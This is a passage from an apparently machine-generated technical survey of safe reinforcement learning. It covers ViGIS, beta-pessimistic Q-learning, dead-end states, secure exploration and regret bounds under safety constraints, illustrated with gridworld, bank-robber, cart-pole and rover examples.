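The agent learns the task in the real environment rather than in the simulator because, they argue, rewards learned there are more accurate. But the simulator can also be inaccurate about safety. If the real road is more slippery than the simulated one, the agent starts with a table that marks some dangerous moves as safe. The two-phase design makes most sense when a simulator reproduces the hazards well but the rewards poorly.

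### Learning the task with the remaining actions

In the second phase, the agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration among the allowed actions only. Because only the choice of action changes, many other reinforcement learning algorithms can replace Q-learning in this phase.

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, so the Q-learning update still takes the maximum over all actions, including the blocked ones. This could make the agent overvalue cells near hazards, where blocked actions are found, but Westley and Rens don't discuss this possibility. Suppose the table starts at 0 and the best allowed action in a cell has a value of −3. A blocked action there keeps its initial value of 0, so the update treats the cell as worth 0. An ordinary agent would eventually try that action and correct its value, but a ViGIS agent never does.

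Lim and colleagues describe how, in general, an agent that never experiences unsafe transitions gets no signal to distinguish them from safe ones, so it can overestimate actions it has never tried. On FrozenLake, a 16-state grid, they trained their own method and ordinary Q-learning on the same safe behaviour, and Q-learning overestimated values near the hazards. Their method reduces this error by penalising departures from the actions usually taken in the safe behaviour. In ViGIS, a simpler solution would be to take the maximum over the allowed actions only.

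### Beta-pessimistic Q-learning

Westley and Rens compared ViGIS with ordinary Q-learning and with beta-pessimistic Q-learning, which Chris Gaskett proposed in 2003. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. Gaskett's version mixes the values of the best and worst next actions:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\left((1-\beta_p)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta_p\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)\right]$$

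The weight $\beta_p$ is separate from the ViGIS threshold $\beta$. When $\beta_p$ is 0, the update is the ordinary one, and when it is 1, the update uses only the worst next action. Suppose that in a cell beside a cliff, the best action has a value of −10 and the worst, stepping off, has a value of −100. With $\beta_p$ at 0.5, the update values this cell at −55. It values a cell away from the cliff, with action values of −14 and −16, at −15. The agent therefore stays away from the cliff even if its moves are exact and it would never choose to step off.

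Westley and Rens set $\beta_p$ to 0.5. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett found that at this value the algorithm was as pessimistic as a method based only on the worst outcome, although it reached the goal in some cases where that method failed. In *Balanced Q-learning*, Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) use the same mixture but adjust the weight during learning. Their $\beta$ is the weight on the best action, so a higher value means less caution. It starts at 1, which is ordinary Q-learning, and falls when the agent's estimates turn out too high. They designed the method mainly to speed up learning.

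Neither version forbids any action, and pessimism, like a penalty, cannot prevent the first fall.

### Taxi world

Taxi world is a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent must drive a taxi to a destination. The grid has up to four kinds of hazard, added in the order cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips 90 degrees to each side with probability 0.1. The agent earns a large reward for reaching the destination, receives a penalty for entering a hazard, and loses 1 point for every other step. An episode ends only when the taxi reaches the destination or falls off a cliff, so one trip can include several violations of the other constraints.

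Westley and Rens ran each experiment 30 times and averaged the results. They tested both variants with thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Higher thresholds generally led to more violations, but early in training, agents with a threshold of 0.5 committed more than agents with 0.8. Westley and Rens could not explain this. With four constraints and zero tolerance, the ViGIS-P score is the average number of hazard types in the next cell divided by four, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks a move only if that average is above 2, and a threshold of 0.8 only if it is above 3.2. ViGIS-P agents with these two thresholds may therefore have had almost the same actions available, but this doesn't explain why the stricter threshold did worse.

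The lowest threshold gave the fewest violations, so Westley and Rens used it to compare the algorithms. With all four hazards, the results were:

| Algorithm | Violations per trial |
|---|---|
| ViGIS-L | 0.20 |
| ViGIS-P | 0.71 |
| Beta-pessimistic Q-learning | about 1.51 |

ViGIS-P had about 53% fewer violations than beta-pessimistic Q-learning, and ViGIS-L had about 87% fewer. Ordinary Q-learning had more violations than either ViGIS variant but earned far more reward than all three safer algorithms. The ViGIS agents' reward was less stable than the beta-pessimistic agent's.

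The zero threshold directly causes some loss of reward. Driving past a hazard in an adjacent cell carries a 10% chance of slipping into it, so ViGIS-P blocks the move. From a cell with a hazard on one side, the only allowed move is directly away from it, so the taxi must take a wider route around each hazard than it does under Q-learning.

ViGIS-L had fewer violations than ViGIS-P with any number of hazards. A likely reason is that it can look further ahead. At a threshold of 0, all the violations happened in two cells that ViGIS-P classifies as safe to enter, but where even the safest moves have a 10% chance of a violation. ViGIS-L can learn to avoid such cells.

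ViGIS-P had many more violations with two hazards than with one, but only slightly more with three or four. Westley and Rens explain that the third and fourth hazards created no more cells of this kind, but left the taxi less room elsewhere, which made it a little more likely to enter the two existing ones. Violations by ViGIS-L, by contrast, rose in proportion to the number of hazards.

The violation counts appear to cover only the second phase and so exclude the violations that ViGIS-L commits in simulation. The rate is also far from zero, since 0.20 violations per trial would mean about 4,000 violations over 20,000 trials.

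The comparison favours ViGIS in two ways. First, ViGIS starts with information that the two Q-learning agents lack. ViGIS-P has the location of every hazard and the exact slip probabilities, and ViGIS-L has everything it learned in the first phase. Second, Westley and Rens compared several ViGIS thresholds and used the best, but tested beta-pessimistic Q-learning with only one weight. The results show that knowing the hazards reduces violations, but not that ViGIS uses this knowledge better than another method would. Testing that would require comparing ViGIS with an algorithm that has the same information, such as a shield.

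### Bank robber

In the second environment, the agent has to reach a bank vault, take the money and return to the entrance without being caught by a guard. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses. After each of the agent's actions, the guard moves to an adjacent open square chosen uniformly at random. The agent receives a small reward for taking the money, a large one for leaving with it, and a large penalty if the guard catches it. It loses 1 point for every other action.

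Westley and Rens set both the tolerance and the threshold to 0, and again used a weight of 0.5 for beta-pessimistic Q-learning. Neither ViGIS variant was caught, while both Q-learning agents were caught in some episodes. Both ViGIS variants also earned very high rewards by the end of training. Their reward curves were almost identical, which Westley and Rens take as evidence that the two variants perform equally well when they find the same safe policy space.

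They attribute the result to the agent's exact control over its own movement. The guard moves at random, but the agent can avoid every square the guard might enter next and still have somewhere to go. The safe actions also left a good route to the money, so the agent lost little reward by avoiding violations, much less than the taxi did.

ViGIS-P's result shows that an agent can learn a task without a single violation if the environment allows it and the agent has the right information in advance. ViGIS-L got its information by being caught in the first phase, so it avoided all violations only from the second phase onward.

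### Cart-pole with a narrower track

The third environment, cart-pole, is a standard control problem. A cart moves along a frictionless track with a pole attached by a free joint, and the agent pushes the cart left or right at each step to keep the pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used version in which the cart starts near the centre. An episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

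Westley and Rens added the constraint that the cart must stay within 0.5 units of the centre, a zone about a fifth as long as the usual track. Leaving this zone counts as a violation but doesn't end the episode.

The position and the other three measurements vary continuously, so the agent cannot keep a table with one row per state. Instead, it uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action. Both agents in the test used a double deep Q-network with three hidden layers of 128 units. This common variant reduces overestimation of the action values. The ViGIS-L agent used another such network to learn which actions are safe. Its threshold was 0.

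For about the first ten trials, neither agent could keep the pole up long enough to leave the zone. After that, both began committing violations. By the end of training, the ordinary agent had averaged 7.92 violations per trial and the ViGIS-L agent 5.65, a reduction of more than 28%. Their rewards were similar, although the ordinary agent earned more on average after about 350 trials.

The improvement is much smaller than in the gridworlds. A threshold of 0 was meant to exclude all detected danger, but the agent still left the zone several times per trial on average or spent several steps outside it. In cart-pole, the safety estimates come from a network and are only approximate, and a moving cart cannot stop immediately.

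The test also compares against only one algorithm. Lim and colleagues tested their method on cart-pole against six others, including several designed to learn from fixed data. They measured danger by the pole's largest angle and compared agents that earned the same reward. Their method generally kept the angle lower, but it performed poorly in two settings where it had to infer the safe behaviour from a dataset and choose from a continuous range of actions. Lim's method assumes that safe behaviour is available from the start, whereas ViGIS-L learns what is safe in its first phase.

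Other results suggest that the remaining violations are avoidable in tasks of this kind. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) includes a cart-pole task in which the cart has to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole must not fall below horizontal. The reward encourages the agent to move close to the limits. The paper's algorithm learned the task without any violations, while the other algorithms had many. The limits and rewards differ from Westley and Rens's, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

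A two-phase design can also work on larger continuous problems if the agent has a suitable model. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains a backup policy that can bring the system to safety, then trains a task policy with an extra layer that corrects unsafe controls. In simulation, this method stayed safe in every test on a unicycle and on a quadrotor drone with a ten-dimensional state. The guarantee requires either a deterministic model of a particular form or a simulator that can calculate how small changes in the controls affect the result. ViGIS-L needs neither, but has no comparable guarantee.

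### Three responses when no action is safe

Restricting the agent to safe actions does not determine what it should do when no action is safe. Westley and Rens give the example of a robot with enough battery power for one more action and no charging station nearby. If a flat battery counts as a violation, every action is unsafe. The same problem arises in the two taxi-world cells where all the violations occurred.

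Westley and Rens compared three responses in taxi world with all four hazards:

- The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward and ignores the danger. Both variants did this in the main taxi-world experiments.
- The agent takes the action with the lowest expected violation.
- The agent takes no action.

For both variants, choosing the lowest expected violation led to fewer violations than choosing the highest reward. Only taking no action removed all violations.

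The second response cannot remove every violation because even the least dangerous action in the two taxi-world cells has a 10% chance of causing one, and this risk accumulates over repeated visits.

For ViGIS-P, the success of the third response follows from its rules. With exact transition probabilities, zero tolerance and a threshold of 0, no move it allows can cause a violation at the next step. A violation can therefore occur only when no allowed move remains, and the agent stops at that point. The same reasoning applies to ViGIS-L only if its first phase has found every danger.

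An agent that stops doesn't finish its task. Westley and Rens note that a program can restart or begin its next trial, but a person may have to move a physical robot. They suggest taking no action when safety matters more than completing the task. Stopping must also be safe. A taxi in a gridworld can stay where it is without harm, but a helicopter that stops controlling its flight may crash.

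## Dead ends: when every available action carries risk

A dead end is a state in which every available action has some chance of leading to a violation, now or later. Stopping prevents violations in the taxi's two bad cells, but a taxi that recognised those cells beforehand could drive around them. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to slow down or turn early because a state can look safe and still lead to a crash. They call dead ends potentially unsafe states and give a procedure that finds all of them if the agent knows where each action can lead.

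### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Whether a state is a dead end depends on the states that can follow it, so the procedure begins with the violations and works backwards. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the set of possible next states, meaning every state that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$ with probability above zero, however small. For an episode of $H$ steps, $\mathcal{U}_H$ is the set of unsafe states, and the earlier sets follow from

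$$\mathcal{U}_h=\mathcal{U}_{h+1}\cup\left\{s : \Delta(s,a)\cap\mathcal{U}_{h+1}\neq\emptyset \text{ for every action } a\right\}$$

The procedure starts with the set of unsafe states. Each round adds every state in which each action has at least one possible next state already in the set. If a state is added in round $k$, no behaviour starting there can rule out a violation within the next $k$ steps. If the environment has finitely many states and its rules don't change over time, the set eventually stops growing, and the final set is valid for episodes of any length.

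The same sets define the safe actions. An action is safe at step $h$ if none of its possible next states is in $\mathcal{U}_{h+1}$.

A feasible policy, one with exactly zero probability of a violation, exists if and only if the start state is outside $\mathcal{U}_1$. If the start state is outside, it has at least one safe action, because otherwise the procedure would have added that state to the set. Every state that action can lead to is also outside the set and so has a safe action too, and this continues to the end of the episode.

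Now suppose the agent starts inside. Whatever it does, it has some chance of landing in the next set, then the one after that, and finally in an unsafe state. The probability of this whole chain is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, since every available action carries this risk.

### Slippery cells

Since a move in taxi world slips to each side 10% of the time, its risk is easy to work out from the hazards next to the cell:

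| Neighbouring hazards | Up | Right | Down | Left | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Right and below | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Above and below | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

With one neighbouring hazard, the agent has one risk-free move, directly away from it. With hazards on two adjacent sides, an agent moving away from one can slip into the other, so the lowest available risk is 10%. In a corridor between two hazards, an agent moving along the corridor can slip into either one, and the lowest risk is 20%.

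These risks accumulate. An agent that makes ten visits to a cell with a 10% risk of violation has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of at least one violation. Over ten steps along a corridor, the chance is 89%.

The table also gives a shortcut for the backward procedure. Under this slip model, a cell joins the set as soon as two of its four neighbours are in it. With one such neighbour, the agent can still move directly away. Take a grid with three hazards (X), a start (S) and a goal (G), where a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place:

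```
.  .  X  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  X  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  X  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  .  .  G
```

In the first round, four cells have two hazards as neighbours and join the set. In the second round, two more cells join because each has two of those four as neighbours. After that, no remaining cell has more than one neighbour in the set. The numbers show the round in which each cell joined:

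```
.  .  X  1  2  .  .
.  .  1  X  1  .  .
.  .  2  1  X  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  .  .  G
```

The start is outside the set, so a feasible policy exists. The agent can drive along the bottom row, and if it slips upward into the fourth row, it can move back down without risk.

The cells marked 2 don't touch any hazard, so a check that covers only the next step would allow all four moves there. But every move has at least a 10% chance of reaching a cell marked 1, where even the safest move has a 10% chance of hitting a hazard. An agent that starts in a cell marked 2 and always takes the safest move therefore still has about a 1% chance of a violation.

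The six cells are dead ends because sideways slips are possible, however unlikely. They would still be dead ends if each slip had a probability of one in a million. If moves were exact, none of them would be dead ends, because each has at least one move that would lead to a harmless cell or leave the agent where it is.

The definition is strict enough to make a cell a dead end even when the risk is tiny. If ten hazards fill the diagonal of a 10-by-10 grid, every other cell is a dead end, including the two corners farthest from the diagonal. With a 10% chance of slipping at each step, a careful agent that starts in one of those corners has only a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a hazard within nine steps. Few designers would worry about that risk, but it is enough to rule out a feasible policy.

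### The two corners in taxi world

According to Westley and Rens, all of the violations at a threshold of zero come from two cells, (1,3) and (1,6), which are corners where the cliff and the high-crime area meet. The safest moves there are up and right, so under the slip model one hazard is to the left and one is below, mirroring the second row of the table.

ViGIS-P's one-step check lets the taxi enter these corners because the corner cells themselves are harmless. Once the taxi is there, no move passes the check. In the main experiments, the taxi then took the move with the highest expected reward, regardless of the danger, and a move towards a hazard carries a 90% risk. Xiong and colleagues' learning algorithm also ignores safety in states where it finds no safe action.

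The backward procedure adds both corners in its first round, and then counts any move that can reach either of them as unsafe. If the hazard below a corner extends to the right, the next cell along has that hazard below it and the corner to its left, so the procedure adds that cell too. When two hazards form an L, the dead ends eventually fill the whole rectangle inside the L. The taxi could have avoided every violation if and only if its starting cell lies outside the final set. ViGIS-P already has the hazard positions and slip probabilities needed to check this.

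ViGIS-L, which can look further ahead, comes closer to the backward procedure. With exact estimates and a threshold of zero, it would block the same moves. It still had some violations, so either its estimates were inexact or the taxi started inside the set.

### A robber with exact moves

Westley and Rens attribute the bank robber's perfect record to its exact control over its own movement. Exact control helps because it reduces the number of possible next states, but the next state also depends on the guard's moves, which the robber doesn't control.

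Suppose the robber (R) is at the closed end of a corridor and the guard (G) stands between it and the exit:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  R  .  G  .  .
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

The guard moves after the robber, to a random adjacent open square, as in Westley and Rens's game. Assume the robber can stay in place by moving into a wall. If the robber steps towards the guard, the guard has a 50% chance of stepping onto it. If the robber stays, the guard moves next to it half the time and then has a 50% chance of catching it on the following turn. The robber's best option therefore carries a 25% chance of capture within two turns, even though each of its moves goes where it intends.

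The same two characters on a ring-shaped corridor give the opposite result:

```
.  .  .
.  #  .
.  .  .
```

When the guard is next to the robber, the robber steps away, which leaves one empty square between them. The guard can close the gap again but cannot land on the robber. This works from every position where they occupy different squares, so the ring has no dead ends.

Whether the robber can avoid every violation therefore depends on the layout. If the vault were three squares inside a dead-end alley, the robber would need six moves to go in and come out. It could enter without risk only when the guard was more than six squares from the alley's entrance, and it would still need somewhere to go after coming out. In Westley and Rens's game, ViGIS-P checked only one step ahead and the guard never caught the robber, so their map evidently left the robber a way out wherever it went.

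Even when moves are inexact, every harmless cell can have a risk-free move. This is true of a slippery grid with a single hazard, because no cell has two hazardous neighbours.

Xiong and colleagues extend their procedure to an opponent that tries to drive the agent into unsafe states. A state joins the unsafe set if, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that could lead into that set. A guard that wanders at random can make every move that a hunting guard can, so both produce the same dead ends. The hunting guard would catch a cornered robber much more often, but a robber that must avoid all risk has to treat the two alike.

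### Certain failure

Some papers use "dead end" in a stronger sense. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for states from which the agent will fail whatever it does, though the episode may continue for many more steps. The taxi's corners and the robber's alley are not dead ends in this sense, because the agent usually gets out.

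*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the same researchers, describes a game in which the agent has to cross a bridge. If the agent steps off, it may fall for a random length of time before losing a life. It gets no signal when it steps off that it has already lost, and it learns almost nothing while falling. Fatemi and his co-authors call this difficulty the bridge effect. It arises when many states in which the agent has already lost lie between it and a distant reward, so that an agent moving at random is more likely to fall than to get across.

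One remedy limits how often the agent may choose a risky action. If an action leads to failure, or to a state from which failure is certain, with probability at least $\lambda$, the agent may choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to either outcome, the agent may choose it with probability at most 20%.

The agent doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it learns them through a second value function, separate from the one for the task. Reaching a failed final state brings −1 and every other step brings 0, with no discounting. Call the exact optimal values of this function $Q_D^*(s,a)$. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, prove that $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$. A policy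 obeys the rule if

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The lowest achievable probability of failure also connects the two senses of "dead end". If failure means a violation, a state is safe when this probability is 0, and failure is certain when it is 1. Any value above 0 makes the state a dead end in the sense of Xiong and colleagues.

The 2019 paper's secure random walk picks each action with probability proportional to its cap. In one of the taxi's corners, the caps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 if a violation counts as failure and the open cells nearby carry no further risk. The agent then chooses each of the two safer moves 45% of the time and each of the two riskier ones 5% of the time, for an overall risk of 18%. The risk would be 50% if it chose uniformly at random and 10% if it always took one of the safer moves.

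The rule makes exploration less wasteful but doesn't aim at zero violations. All estimates start at 0, so the agent initially explores at random and has to fail to learn. The rule can also become impossible to satisfy. If an agent has only two actions and each fails 90% of the time, each may take up at most 10% of the choices, which leaves no permitted action for the other 80%.

The 2021 paper applied the idea to recorded treatments of intensive-care patients with sepsis, where trying out treatments to learn from them would be unethical. One neural network estimated the risk of death, and another estimated the chance of recovery to confirm the states the first had flagged. The researchers concluded that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases a full day before death. These estimates come from past records, so they can point to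 treatments worth avoiding but cannot show how a particular patient would have responded to a different treatment.

An estimate of whether a state is a dead end must assume the best available behaviour, not the agent's current behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) gives failure a cost of 1, discounted by $\gamma$ at each step. In a state from which failure always follows within $H$ steps, the expected cost is at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ even under the best policy, while in a safe state the best policy has a cost of 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $H$ at 10, any threshold between 0 and about 0.39 separates the two. The paper compares this with a method that measures danger under the current task policy. That method mistakes some safe states for dead ends because a half-trained policy would fail there, so the agent explores less than it safely could.

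### No way back

A third group of methods is concerned with whether the agent can return. The paper *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* cites this idea alongside certain failure as an example of how much notions of safety vary. The three conditions can come apart:

| Situation | Some risk is unavoidable | Failure is certain | Return is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
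| Taxi in a corner between two hazards | yes | no | no |
| Robot falling off a table | yes | yes | yes |
| Rover parked in a crater it cannot climb out of | no | no | yes |

The rover is in no danger. It just cannot explore anything else.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety in terms of the agent's ability to return to states it has left. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that the environment was ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent can then recover from every mistake, so it can head for the states it has visited least. The efficiency guarantees of these algorithms no longer hold for systems such as a helicopter, which cannot get back into the air by itself after a crash.

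Requiring a certain return would be too strict, because a physical system nearly always has some small chance of breaking. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the designer choose a safety level $\delta$. The agent explores with an outward policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time $T$, for example when fuel runs low, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outward policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

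$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\left[\Pr\left(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r\right)\right]\ge\delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $S_T$ is the state when the agent is recalled, and $\beta$ is the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. The same return policy has to work for all of these possibilities. If the way home is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, a route exists in every case, but the agent doesn't know which one to take.

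Replacing the belief with a single average model can also mislead. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of never getting through.

If the designer tolerates some risk, a list of safe states and safe actions is no longer enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of two policies that start with the same action, but one takes a risky action only occasionally and stays within the limit, while the other keeps taking risks until it gets stuck for good. The difference arises because risk accumulates, as in the ten visits to the taxi's corner, where each visit carries the same risk but the total depends on the number of visits. The backward procedure avoids this difficulty only because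 it allows no risk at any step, so the total stays at zero however many steps the agent takes.

Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof starts with the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a given formula true. They construct an environment where each variable controls whether the agent can leave certain states, and a path home exists exactly when the values make the formula true. The agent doesn't know the values, so deciding whether it has any chance of getting home also solves the original problem. The difficulty comes from the agent's uncertainty about which states lead to which. When the possible next states are known, the backward procedure needs at most one round per state.

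The algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the average model and subtracts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy within the safety limit. Every policy it accepts is $\delta$-safe, but it can also reject some $\delta$-safe policies. In one small grid, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

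They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured learning by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the height of the ground, in terms of entropy, over 15,000 steps:

| Safety level | Accepted chance of not getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
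|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 35,975 |
| No limit | any | 3,214 |

Among the three safety levels, the rover learned less at the stricter ones. It learned more than four times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98, but few owners of a real rover would accept a 30% chance of losing it. A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. The rover with no limit learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a limit of 0.98 applied to the average model did just as badly, which supports accounting for uncertainty. The terrain was unusually well suited to showing the benefit of caution, since a stuck rover also stops learning. An agent that restarts after each failure would lose less by taking risks.

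### Stopping

The backward procedure treats stopping as another action. If stopping in a harmless state always keeps the agent in that state, then every harmless state has at least one safe action and none can be a dead end. This is why taking no action removed all violations in taxi world, even in the two corners.

The robber isn't safe standing still in the blind alley, because the guard can still reach it. Stopping may not help in Westley and Rens's example of a robot with enough battery power for one more action, either. If the robot also uses power while idle, the battery will run flat anyway.

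Stopping has to be reliable as well. Suppose the taxi parks beside a cliff, and at each step there is a 0.1% chance that its brakes fail and it rolls over the edge. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a fall is about 63%. Stopping there is not a safe action, because the possible next states include going over the cliff.

Sometimes the agent can arrange its exploration so that stopping remains safe. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice pilot learns to fly a model helicopter by lifting it slightly off the ground and quickly putting it down again. Until the pilot is more skilled, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if the pilot shuts it down, which would destroy it at a greater height.

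An agent that stops gives up its task, even when stopping is safe and reliable. It can stop less often by running the backward procedure without the stop action, which identifies the states it should avoid. It then needs to stop only if it enters one of those states anyway.

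## What an agent must know before it acts

The backward procedure requires a list of the unsafe states and of every state each action can lead to. An agent without this list has to learn it by acting, and the action that reveals a danger may be a violation. An agent therefore needs some prior knowledge to avoid every violation, though not necessarily a complete model of the environment.

### Two buildings that look the same

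Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a corridor and earns 1 point per trip. The corridor has a closed door halfway along. In building A, the door opens onto a shortcut, and a trip through it earns 3 points. In building B, the door opens onto a staircase, and a robot that goes through it falls, which is a violation. The buildings are otherwise identical.

Until the robot opens the door, it observes the same things in both buildings, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever opens the door. In building B, it falls with probability $p$. In building A, it misses the shortcut with probability $1-p$, which loses it 2 points on every trip. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A robot that must never fall has to keep $p$ at 0. Over 1,000 trips in building A, it then loses 2,000 points, even though the door there is harmless.

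In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) describe an extreme case called the "Heaven or Hell problem". One of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other does unlimited harm, and an agent with no further information can only guess which is which.

The argument has five premises, and a method can escape the conclusion only by giving up at least one of them:

| Premise | Alternative |
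|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know what is behind the door. | Give it a map of the building. |
| Nothing it can safely observe is a clue. | Assume that danger changes gradually from place to place. |
| Nobody can tell it. | Let it ask someone who knows. |
| A single fall is unacceptable. | Allow a limited number of violations. |
| It must earn as much as the best safe policy. | Let it keep to the corridor, or aim only to match a mentor. |

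### The formal version

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove a general form of the argument. Their learner chooses one action in each of $T$ rounds. An action $a$ is safe if $f^*(a)\le 0$. The learner doesn't know $f^*$, but it knows a set of candidate functions that includes it. After each round, it receives a noisy measurement of $f^*$ at the action it chose. It also starts with a few actions that are safe under every candidate, since otherwise it couldn't be sure that its first choice was safe.

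Suppose there is a set of actions $P^*$ that includes these initial actions and has three properties:

- Every action in $P^*$ is safe.
- Even if the learner knew $f^*$ exactly for all of $P^*$, every action outside it would still be unsafe under some remaining candidate.
- The best action in $P^*$ loses at least $c^*$ more per round than the best safe action overall.

A learner that guarantees safety in every round, with high probability, can then never leave $P^*$, so

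$$\text{Regret}_T \ge c^*\,T$$

Regret here is the total loss compared with always taking the best safe action. In the delivery example, $P^*$ contains only the corridor and $c^*$ is 2.

One of their examples, reduced to one dimension, is a dial with settings from −1 to 1. Setting $a$ is safe if $f a\le 0$, where $f$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the learner knows only that 0 is safe. At 0, the product is 0 whatever $f$ is, so the learner can't find out which way to turn the dial, however many times it measures there.

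The problem becomes solvable if the limit is slightly looser, such as $fa\le 0.1$. Every setting between −0.1 and 0.1 is then safe for every possible $f$, so the learner can estimate $f$ from repeated measurements at 0.1. If it finds that $f$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, every setting up to 0.5 must be safe. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm works this way. It finds an action that would be good under some remaining candidate for $f$, then scales it down until it is safe under all of them. For linear constraints, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round approaches zero while every action stays safe with high probability.

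Most of the difficulty comes from requiring safety in every round. Sridharan and Yoo show that if only the sum of the constraint values has to stay small, the learner can take any action that might be safe and correct its mistakes later. Safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in that sum, as they can under an expected-cost budget.

### How few violations are enough

Xiong and colleagues allow some violations. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts without knowing the costs or transitions and initially treats every state as safe. Each visit to a state gives a noisy measurement of its cost. After $n$ visits, the algorithm averages the measurements, subtracts a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and marks the state as unsafe only if the result exceeds the threshold. It also records every next state it sees after each action. Before each episode, it runs the backward procedure on these records and plans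 a route using only actions that still look safe.

A slightly unsafe state does less harm per visit than a very unsafe one, but it takes so much longer to detect that it does more harm in total before the agent avoids it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent needs about $1/g^2$ visits to detect a state whose cost exceeds the threshold by $g$. Each visit adds $g$ to the step-wise total, so the state adds about $1/g$ before the agent starts avoiding it. An excess of 0.1 adds about 10 over 100 visits, and an excess of 0.01 adds about 100 over 10,000 visits.

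For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in all, Xiong and colleagues prove that with high probability the total violation is at most about

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$$

The first term comes from excesses that are too small to detect in time. If the agent spreads its steps evenly, it visits each state $T/S$ times and can miss an excess of about $\sqrt{S/T}$. Over $T$ steps, this adds up to $\sqrt{ST}$.

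The second term comes from transitions the agent has not seen before. Each one can make the plan fail for the rest of the episode, which is at most $H$ steps. A transition is a combination of step, state, action and next state, so there are $S^2AH$ possible transitions, and each can be new only once.

With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the second term is 16 million, so the bound is informative only for very long runs. Over 10 billion steps, the first term is 1 million, and the two terms together average less than 0.002 per step.

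If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the first term becomes $S$ divided by that gap. The total then stops growing with time, apart from logarithmic factors.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most 1/24 of the highest conceivable reward in every environment, then in some environment its expected total violation is at least proportional to $\sqrt{ST}$. The condition on regret excludes agents that stay safe by never exploring. The hard environments must contain states that are only just unsafe, because the total violation would grow more slowly if every unsafe state were clearly unsafe.

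The constraint can also make the task itself slower to learn. Xiong and colleagues construct environments that an algorithm could learn with regret well below $\sqrt{T}$ if safety didn't matter. But any algorithm that keeps its violations low enough has regret of at least about $\sqrt{T}$ in one of them.

### Learning a table of forbidden actions

SUCBVI needs many visits to a state because its cost measurements are noisy. If the agent can tell for certain when damage occurs, one violation is enough to rule out an action. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, use such a signal, $d$, which is 1 if a step causes damage and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps a second table next to its Q-table, with every entry starting at 0, and updates it after each step:

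$$B(s,a)\leftarrow-\infty\quad\text{if } d=1 \text{ or } \max_{a'}B(s',a')=-\infty$$

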